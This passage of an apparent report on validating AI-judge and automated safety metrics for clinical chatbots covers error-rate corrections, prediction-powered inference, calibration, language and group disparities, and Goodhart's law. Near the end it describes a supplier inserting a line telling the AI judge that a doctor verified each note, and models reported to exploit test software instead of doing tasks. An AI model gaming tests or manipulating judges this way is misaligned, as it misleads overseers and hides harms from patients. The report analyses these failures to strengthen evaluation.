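Papers on AI judges usually write the formula the other way round, with "correct" as the positive class. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these symbols:

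| Their symbol | Their meaning | Equivalent here | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of outputs that are correct | 1 − harm rate | 98% |
| p | Share the judge calls correct | 1 − flag rate | 93.3% |
| q₁ | Their sensitivity | Specificity | 95% |
| q₀ | Their specificity | Sensitivity | 90% |

Their formula, θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1), gives 0.833 ÷ 0.85 = 98%, the same answer. A reader who copies a "sensitivity" from such a paper into the harm formula without swapping the two figures will get the wrong rate.

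### The uncertainty in the corrected rate

In practice, the hospital has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from notes that experts have labelled. For large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = (A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) ÷ number of notes scored
- B = harm rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of harmful notes labelled
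- C = (1 − harm rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of safe notes labelled

Suppose the metric scores 10,000 notes, and experts have separately labelled 200 harmful notes and 400 safe ones:

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A: flag rate | 0.0000063 | 5% |
| B: sensitivity | 0.0000002 | under 1% |
| C: specificity | 0.0001140 | 95% |

The sum is 0.0001205. Dividing by 0.85² gives a variance of 0.000167, so the standard error is 0.0129, or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is 2% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points. After replacing the negative lower end with zero, the hospital can say only that between 0% and 4.5% of its notes are harmful. Scoring a million notes instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow this interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 safe notes.

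Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval that works better in small samples. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind the sensitivity and the specificity, and about two of each to the count of flags. For the hospital, this interval runs from 0% to about 4.3%. They also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, using 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labelled ones. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

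They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between harmful and safe outputs. In this report's terms, the best ratio of harmful to safe labels is roughly:

flag rate ÷ (1 − flag rate) × √((1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − specificity))

For the hospital, the ratio is about 0.1, or 55 harmful notes to 545 safe ones. The margin would shrink from 2.5 points to 2.2 with the same 600 labels. Evaluators can label a small pilot sample, with perhaps ten notes of each kind, to get rough error rates to use in the rule. The rule applies only to estimating the harm rate, so a hospital that wants to know what its metric misses still needs plenty of harmful notes.

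None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the experts. If 2% of notes were harmful, and doctors caught all of them but also called 1% of safe notes harmful, they would report a rate of about 3%, and the corrected rate would be an estimate of that 3%.

### When the labels alone do better

If doctors are going to label 600 notes anyway, they could label a random sample and count the harmful ones. At a harm rate of 2%, the rate estimated this way has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, less than half the corrected rate's margin.

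Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than this simple count. The table applies their formula to a metric whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, with an unlimited supply of scored outputs and the same large number of random labels for both methods:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Harm rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
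| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

For a harm that affects 2% of outputs, both figures would have to be about 98%. The researchers tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None was accurate enough at any harm rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

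Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that does not need the sensitivity or specificity and makes no assumptions about how the metric works. Experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the metric scores both that sample and the rest. Its simplest, untuned form is:

harm rate = flag rate in the unlabelled notes + (experts' harm rate − flag rate in the labelled notes)

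Suppose doctors label 600 random notes and call 12 harmful (2.0%), while the metric flags 40 of the same notes (6.7%). The metric also flags 6.7% of 10,000 other notes. The corrected rate is estimated as 6.7 + (2.0 − 6.7) = 2.0%, where the part in brackets estimates how far the metric is off on average.

The margin is about 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the doctors' labels alone, so using the metric's 10,000 extra scores makes the estimate less precise. The cause is false alarms, which account for about 29 of the 40 flags in the labelled sample. Another random sample might contain 35 false alarms and still have 12 harmful notes. The labels alone would again give 2.0%, but the flag rate in the sample would rise to 7.7% and the estimate would drop to 1.0%. When harm is rare, the number of false alarms varies more from sample to sample than the number of harmful notes, and the untuned method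 adds that variation to the result.

Tuned versions, such as one called PPI++, give the metric a weight:

harm rate = experts' harm rate + weight × (flag rate in the unlabelled notes − flag rate in the labelled notes)

A weight of 1 gives the untuned form, and a weight of 0 ignores the metric. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, even if the metric is biased, and that a suitable weight keeps the variance no higher than it would be with labels alone. For the hospital, the best weight is about 0.25. Six extra false alarms then move the estimate by a quarter of a point instead of a full point, and the margin is about 1.0 point. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the weight from their labels, which can reduce that small gain.

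The metric is much more useful when harm is common. These are the approximate margins for 600 random labels and 10,000 other scored notes, with the same sensitivity and specificity:

| Method | 2% of notes harmful | 30% of notes harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±1.1 points | ±3.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.1 points | ±2.5 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 points | ±2.2 points |
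| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.0 point | ±2.1 points |

(The Rogan-Gladen margin at 2% is smaller than before because a random sample of 600 contains about 588 safe notes instead of 400.)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this order of the three corrections always holds in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they also showed that no method of this general kind can beat the tuned version. Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which experts had labelled 1% to 10%. Tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than untuned ones. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as tuned ones.

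The team then tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used 10% of the votes as labels and two OpenAI models as judges:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 points |

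An interval 76 points wide covers most of the possible win rates, so the Rogan-Gladen results were useless. The table has no row for labels alone, but each comparison had 41 to 49 labels, which by the usual formula would give intervals only about 24 to 26 points wide. Using the judges therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed. The judges were poor at this task, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46.

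### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that disappointing results like this are partly unavoidable. If r is the correlation between the metric's verdicts and the experts', a correction can make each expert label worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − r²) labels, however many outputs the metric scores. For the hospital, r² is 0.23, so 600 labels can be worth at most about 775. If 30% of the notes were harmful, r² would be 0.72 and they could be worth up to about 2,100.

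Their main result is that a metric can at most halve the number of expert labels needed if it agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but on no more than the share that experts call safe. This condition is easy to meet when harm is rare. The hospital's metric agrees with the experts on 94.9% of notes, which is less than the 98% that are safe, so the limit applies. The metric could save more than half the labels only if it agreed with the experts more often than a program that never flags anything, which would agree with them on 98% of notes.

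The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of labels and an estimate that is right on average. For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. In their experiments with pass-or-fail scores on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are also possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

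A metric can agree closely with doctors without reducing the number of labels they need to provide. If doctors judge 2% of notes harmful, a metric that flags a random 2% would have the correct flag rate and agree with the doctors about 96% of the time. But its flags would be uncorrelated with harm, so they could not replace any of the doctors' labels.

A metric may save the doctors more reading if evaluators use it to choose which notes they read. Reading 300 flagged and 300 unflagged notes and reweighting the results, as described for rare harms, would give a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. That figure is optimistic because 300 unflagged notes would contain less than one harmful note on average.

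*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested how many labels AI judges save. People with experience in the occupation rated AI-written answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits. On 4,501 test ratings, these workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable. Estimates from the 33 versions of AI judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

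The researchers then simulated having worker ratings for between 5% and 50% of the tasks and supplemented them with scores from several judges. Estimates that used calibrated judge scores typically varied as much as estimates from the worker ratings alone, and their intervals were wider whatever share of tasks had ratings. With weak judges, giving the raw scores full weight made the estimates vary up to 1.8 times as much as those from the ratings alone. Tuning the weight on raw scores prevented this, but the variation was still between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of the ratings alone.

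Little more was possible, because even the best judge's calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, 100 ratings combined with those scores are worth about 109 ratings alone. Each answer had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation was probably disagreement among workers, which no judge could have predicted. A metric that agrees closely with a panel of doctors on a narrow question should save more ratings.

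### When the labels come from another system

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same outputs whose harm rate it estimates. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use labels from elsewhere, provided the metric's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the hospital has labels only for an older system, whose notes were harmful 10% of the time and flagged 13.5% of the time, so the flag rate was 3.5 points too high. Subtracting 3.5 points from the new system's flag rate of 6.7% gives 3.2%, but the true rate is 2%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 2%, because it adjusts for how many safe notes there are to be falsely flagged.

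Lee and colleagues consider this a major advantage, since evaluators often collect labels once and reuse them. They confirmed it in simulations where the judge's error rates stayed fixed while the share of correct answers changed. In practice, the error rates may also change. A new system may make subtler mistakes, which lowers the metric's sensitivity, or write longer notes, which gives the metric more to flag by mistake.

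Even a small difference in the metric's error rates between two systems can distort a comparison. Suppose systems A and B both produce harmful notes 2% of the time, but the metric's specificity is 95% on A's notes and 93% on B's. The metric then flags 6.7% of A's notes and 8.7% of B's. Correcting both flag rates with A's error rates gives 2.0% for A and 4.3% for B, so B appears to produce harmful notes more than twice as often as A.

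Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. Two AI judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
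| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake worse. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong answer. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Only the tuned method put the right model ahead, but it greatly overstated the lead.

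The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, Youden's index was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. Fiedler shows that any difference in the judge's performance between two models creates an error in the comparison that grows in proportion to 1 ÷ Youden's index. Evaluators should therefore estimate the index separately for each system, with an interval, before they apply the same error rates to all of them. This requires labels for every system, so sharing error rates saves less labelling. Sharing can also mislead when the index does not clearly differ between systems. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied but shared error rates still produced a confident lead for Qwen.

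### Calibrating graded scores

For graded scores, evaluators can use isotonic regression, the never-falling curve that the South African team used to convert its jury's scores to the panels' scale. Suppose a metric and a panel of doctors both score 100 notes from 1 to 5:

| Metric's score | Number of notes | Doctors' average score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.2 | 3.12 |
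| 3 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The doctors' average falls from 3.2 to 3.0 as the metric's score rises from 2 to 3, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint average, (30 × 3.2 + 20 × 3.0) ÷ 50 = 3.12. If the merge had caused another fall, the method would have merged again. Calibration raises the metric's average score from 2.4 to 3.04, which matches the doctors' average.

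The averages always match on the notes used to fit the curve, as *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) acknowledges for its own calibrated jury. The match is therefore no evidence that the metric is good. Evaluators need to test the curve on notes they didn't use to fit it, and they need enough notes at every score. In the example, the top two points of the curve are based on only ten notes each.

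Calibration can also make prediction-powered inference more precise. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that using raw scores from automated evaluators often made estimates of human preferences much less precise than using human labels alone. Calibrating the scores first prevented most of this loss of precision. A linear adjustment did fairly well, which suggests that the main problem was the scale of the scores.

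### Why single verdicts stay unreliable

Calibration gives all notes with the same raw score the same new score. Of the 50 notes that now score 3.12, the doctors might have given 10 a score of 1 and 20 a score of 4 or 5. The average is right for the group, but the new score doesn't distinguish the 10 dangerous notes from the 20 good ones.

This also affects any count based on a threshold. If the hospital counts notes that score at least 4, it will count none of these 50, although the doctors would count 20. Lyu and Thompson observed the same effect. Isotonic calibration reduced the judges' average error to at most 0.003 points on the nine-point scale. But when they counted answers with a calibrated score of at least 7 as acceptable, the acceptable share was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points.

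Calibrating the probability that an answer was acceptable, instead of its average score, reduced that error to 0.1 points or less. But giving every answer the same probability, based only on the workers' overall acceptance rate, worked just as well, so an accurate total doesn't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. For individual answers, the best calibrated judge had a typical error of 1.85 points. This was hardly better than giving every answer the average rating, which would have a typical error of 1.94 points, the standard deviation of the workers' ratings.

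The same applies to pass-or-fail metrics. Correcting the hospital's rate from 6.7% to 2% does not change any of the 670 flags or find the 20 harmful notes that the metric missed. A flagged note has a 27% chance of being harmful, and an unflagged one about 0.2%. These figures can help the hospital decide which notes doctors should read first, but a doctor still has to read a flagged note to tell whether it is one of the 180 harmful notes or the 490 false alarms.

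## Checking the metric across languages and groups of people

A metric's sensitivity can differ between groups of patients, just as it can between AI systems, and an average over all patients can hide the difference. Suppose a metric checks 10,000 chatbot answers, 9,000 for patients who write in one language (group A) and 1,000 for patients who write in another (group B). Experts would call 10% of the answers in each group harmful. The metric raises no false alarms, but it catches 95% of the harmful answers in group A and only 60% in group B:

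| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Measured harm rate | 9.5% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Missed harms per 1,000 answers | 5 | 40 | 8.5 |

The pooled sensitivity of 91.5% looks good because 90% of the harmful answers come from group A. The chatbot appears safer for group B because the metric misses eight times as many harms per answer there. Correcting both rates with the pooled sensitivity gives 10.4% for group A and 6.6% for group B, so the chatbot still looks safer for group B. Correcting each rate with that group's own sensitivity brings both back to 10%.

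The groups may also differ in what counts as harmful. Advice to get a brain scan the same day may be sound in a large city but useless in a village hours from the nearest scanner, so city doctors might approve an answer that the village's health workers would reject. More ratings from city doctors would not reveal this disagreement, so some experts have to come from the group itself.

### Dialects and languages in toxicity classifiers

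Early evidence of both problems came from classifiers that detect toxic social media posts. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

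Part of the bias came from the human labels. When Sap's team told annotators each tweet's likely dialect, the annotators called fewer tweets offensive. Validating against the original labels would therefore have given a classifier a higher score for repeating the annotators' mistakes.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer and then use to train chatbots. The models matched human preferences less often on African American Language than on White Mainstream English (4% lower accuracy on average), and they often gave texts in the dialect lower scores.

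Sabadin and colleagues also tested five openly available systems on messages in 11 languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some messages were hateful without using slurs or insults. Others were harmless but resembled hate, such as posts that quote an insult in order to condemn it. These are some of the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that screens text for safety:

| Language | Harmless messages flagged | Hateful messages missed | Ranking score |
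|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 0.54 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a hateful message as more harmful than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who counted only false alarms would conclude that the model treats Hindi speakers best. A simple keyword list did even better by that standard, but it flagged no Hindi messages at all, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi words were in a different script from the messages.

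A larger model did not solve the problem. The 8B model's average ranking score in nine languages was about 0.16 higher than that of a smaller model from the same family, but its score was only 0.04 higher in Arabic and no higher in Hindi. These models are designed to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the error rates may not apply to their normal use. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds online safety systems.

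### Five AI judges in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI judges and Rwandan clinicians scored medical advice. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions to simulate requests for clinical support, and five AI models and local clinicians answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored the answers to 524 questions (416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda) from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart.

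Five AI judges scored the same answers. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column shows how much further each judge was from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English:

| AI judge | Equivalent criteria, of 11 | Typical error | Change in Kinyarwanda, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
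| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed | 0.05 worse |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 0.24 worse |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh | 0.12 worse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient | 0.10 worse (uncertain) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 0.13 better |

The judges' errors also shifted in different directions in Kinyarwanda, where MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 became harsher. A chatbot could therefore seem to improve or deteriorate depending on the judge. An equally weighted jury of all five judges hardly changed between languages, but it was equivalent to the clinicians on only one criterion, compared with five for the best weighted jury.

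Even "equivalent" is a weak result, because it describes average scores, not individual answers. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two AI judges and 0.32 between two clinicians, but only 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician.

The AI judges failed most clearly at detecting demographic bias, such as advice that treats patients differently because of their sex or income. The clinicians saw some potential for it, but the AI judges found none in about 3,000 answers. Few validation studies would detect such a failure, since they rarely test for bias across groups.

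The clinicians' scores also have limits. The clinicians rated answers by fellow clinicians more highly, which may be because those answers were better or because the style was familiar. The six clinicians had only three to five years of experience, and the Kinyarwanda results are based on 108 questions.

### A health benchmark built by its users

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot users in India to decide what a health benchmark should contain. Five civil society organisations suggested topics and described good answers. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. In one question, a person with diabetes wanted to control it without medication. In another, a person with dengue fever had heard that papaya leaves would help.

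Three AI models answered every question. Native speakers and two AI judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Each judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with the other's, but only about 0.13 with the human ratings. The judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the native speakers marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and poor use of the language.

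The judges' average scores put the three models in roughly the same order as the human scores. But in pairwise comparisons, people preferred Qwen3's answers, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's in all three languages. Sarvam-M, as a judge, also chose Qwen3's answers over its own.

These results show that the judges' scores were a poor substitute for users' opinions of individual answers, but not that the judges missed medical dangers. The human raters were not clinicians, and they said that accuracy was hard to assess. The low correlation is partly due to the judges' nearly constant scores, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two human raters would agree. A larger project has since collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*.

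### Mixed results in other languages

AI judges do not always perform worse outside English. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 rubric decisions about a medical assistant. Agreement was above 91% for every type of task and criterion in both English and Chinese. As in other medical studies, narrow questions probably made agreement easier.

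Scores on a scale were less consistent in *HealMed* (2026), which compared an AI judge with medical experts in three languages. In Thai, their average scores differed by at most 0.13 points out of 5. In Chinese, the judge scored safety 0.49 points lower than the experts did, and in Japanese it scored clinical appropriateness 0.76 points lower. A model that was equally good in all three languages would therefore appear worse in Japanese than in Thai.

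Correlations can hide such shifts. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of general language tasks, found that the scores of three AI judges had a correlation of about 0.8 with human scores, both in languages with many resources for training AI and in those with few. But the judges scored answers about 0.3 points too low in the better-resourced languages and had no average error in the others. If models really do better in the better-resourced languages, an evaluator who compared the judges' raw scores would underestimate the gap.

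Averages over several languages can also hide low agreement in some of them. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's safety verdicts agreed with those of bilingual annotators with an average kappa of 0.63 across South Asian languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes another study in which agreement on paired comparisons averaged 0.49 but was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. The judge in that study still ranked the models much as people did (Kendall's tau of 0.76).

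The rubric may favour one language or culture. HealthBench's criteria are in English. In exploratory checks for *Judging the Judges* (2026), English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers, and translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' scores. But translation does not adapt the criteria to local customs or services. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) used HealthBench to test a sexual and reproductive health chatbot for an underserved community in India. The chatbot's answers scored consistently low, and the researchers warn that such benchmarks reflect Western norms.

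### How raters' backgrounds affect the reference

Even within one country and language, the measured harm rate depends on who the raters are. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 people in the US to rate 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After removing careless raters, they had 104 ratings per conversation from people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

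Safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The share rated unsafe was therefore about 26 percentage points higher among experts, so a metric that matched one group's verdicts would be badly wrong when checked against the other's.

In 2026, Omar and colleagues used these ratings to test whether AI judges could replace human raters. Four models passed when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings, but only one passed within every ethnic group. The other three failed among Latino raters, possibly because Latino raters agreed with one another more than other groups did, and the test allows a smaller loss when human agreement is high. Agreement among all the raters was only about 0.2, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend using the test.

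Their simulations show why a pooled test can hide this problem. When two groups of raters had different standards, a judge usually passed if it followed the larger group but rarely if it followed the smaller one.

Groups of raters can disagree because some people misunderstood the task, as well as because their values differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted simple rules to the DICES raters' labels to find out what each person treated as unsafe. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. But some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user's messages as well as the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix that misunderstanding, whereas the disagreement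 over tea requires a decision about which standard to apply.

It is also unclear whose standards AI judges tend to follow. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2024) found that AI labels of offensive text were closer to White raters' labels than to Black raters' on several datasets. An earlier study of GPT-4 on DICES found no clear pattern.

### Multicalibration

Calibrating a metric with a single curve can leave large errors within groups. Suppose a metric gives each of 1,000 notes a 10% probability of being harmful, and doctors find that 100 are. The metric is calibrated across all the notes, but 72 of the 900 English notes are harmful (8%), compared with 28 of the 100 Kinyarwanda notes (28%). The metric therefore understates the risk in Kinyarwanda by 18 percentage points.

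Multicalibration requires the average error to be small within many groups at once, and at every level of the score:

|average of (expert verdict − metric's probability)| ≤ a small tolerance, for each group and each range of scores

The expert verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Groups can overlap, so a note about an older woman who speaks Kinyarwanda counts towards her age, sex and language groups. A typical algorithm finds a group and score range with a large average error, adjusts the scores there, and repeats until none remain.

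*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applied this idea to AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Its method, CallM, learns from human choices and a numerical representation of the answers' text, so it can find some groups that nobody has named. The researchers tested it on five datasets, grouping comparisons by the order of the answers, their relative length and whether they came from the judge's own model family. The median reduction in error was about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

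Giving CallM the group each comparison belonged to reduced the remaining length error by another 32% on average. A hospital that knows its patients' languages should therefore include them in the calibration data. But the experiments covered properties of answers, not groups of people, so they do not show how well the method would work for patients.

The method also gives weaker protection to small groups. Other things being equal, the paper's mathematical guarantee allows an average error about ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for the whole dataset. Groups missing from the calibration data may get no protection. More data would not help much if the metric cannot distinguish harmful from harmless outputs in a language, as with Hindi written in Latin letters.

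### How many expert labels each group needs

The number of labels depends on what the evaluators want to find out:

| Purpose | Minimum for each group |
|---|---|
| Detect an error rate of 20% in one group when it is 10% in the others | About 200 relevant cases |
| Detect an error rate of 15% in one group when it is 10% in the others | About 800 relevant cases |
| Test whether an AI judge can replace a human rater | Often about 100 outputs, each with at least three ratings from the group |
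| Use human labels to correct an AI judge's results | At least 30 outputs |

The first two figures, from Sabadin and colleagues, give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The third comes from Omar and colleagues, and the last from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Thirty labels are far too few for rare harms, because if 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 30 will contain none more than half the time.

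For sensitivity, the relevant cases are harmful outputs. In the example at the start of this section, group B has only 100, so even labelling all 1,000 of its answers would not provide 200. Evaluators can still use their labels better by not dividing them in proportion to the groups' sizes. These are the 95% intervals for sensitivity if experts label 200 harmful answers:

| Harmful answers labelled | Group A (true sensitivity 95%) | Group B (true sensitivity 60%) |
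|---|---|---|
| 180 from A, 20 from B | 91% to 97% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 from each | 89% to 98% | 50% to 69% |

An equal split makes the estimate for group B much more precise and the estimate for group A only slightly less precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends collecting more human ratings where the AI judge predicts them poorly.

Small samples can also show differences where none exist. *Script Gap* (2025) checked an AI judge on 20 patient messages in each of six languages written in Latin letters. The judge agreed with a person on 90% of the messages in Marathi and 75% in Nepali. With so few messages, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97% in Marathi and from 53% to 89% in Nepali, so the judge may be equally good in both.

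The more groups evaluators compare, the larger the gap they will find by chance between the best and worst results. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%. The average gap between the best and worst language was 9.2 percentage points. They recommend randomly reassigning the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Evaluators should also publish the worst group's error rate with its uncertainty interval and number of cases.

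When a group has too few harmful outputs to measure the metric's sensitivity, evaluators can collect more over time or ask native speakers to plant known errors in safe ones. Merging small groups into an "other languages" category produces a narrower interval, but the combined rate may not describe any of them. If the sensitivity in a group remains unknown, experts can estimate the harm rate without the metric by reading a random sample of answers. Reading 300 from group B would give a rate of about 10%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, which is closer to the true rate than the metric's 6%.

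## Checking whether scores can rise without safety improving

A metric that matched experts when evaluators validated it can stop matching them once developers use it to improve a system. Suppose 10% of a system's notes are harmful, and a metric with no false alarms catches 80% of them, so it flags 8% of all notes. After six months of development, it flags only 4%. The harm rate may have fallen to 5%, if the metric still catches 80% of harmful notes, or it may have stayed at 10% while harmful notes became harder to detect, so that the metric now catches only 40% of them.

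### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. A later, better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

**Regressional** failures occur because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a note-writing system that all have a true safety score of 80. If the metric's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7 on average, but only about 80 on new notes. The problem can be worse if the metric sometimes makes very large errors, such as giving full marks to a dangerous note. *On Goodhart's law, with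 an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers are associated with worse true results.

**Extremal** failures occur when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which evaluators tested the metric. Among notes of 200 to 600 words, longer ones may well be more useful. But a system trained to write longer notes may produce notes of 3,000 words, in which a busy doctor no longer finds the allergy.

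**Causal** failures occur when a developer changes something that correlates with safety but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to tell patients when to return to hospital, so notes with that advice may contain fewer errors. Adding the advice to every note raises the score without making any note more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be long, although lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative.

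**Adversarial** failures involve someone with a different goal from the evaluator's. A supplier whose payment depends on a low hallucination rate could add a line to each note telling the AI judge that a doctor had already verified it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

The same symptom can fit several of these explanations. For example, if scores rise along with answer length, the explanation could be extremal, causal or adversarial. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore treats the four forms as hypotheses that need evidence of the mechanism.

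### Deliberate gaming and drift

Only adversarial failures require anyone to have a conflicting goal. Much of the risk comes from drift, in which developers keep the versions that score best, or training reinforces whatever behaviour raised the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns through such training to raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

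Contracts, audits and keeping the metric secret can deter a supplier from cheating, but they do little to stop a well-meaning team from drifting towards changes that raise the score without improving safety. AI systems can also exploit a test directly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which leading models exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of doing the task.

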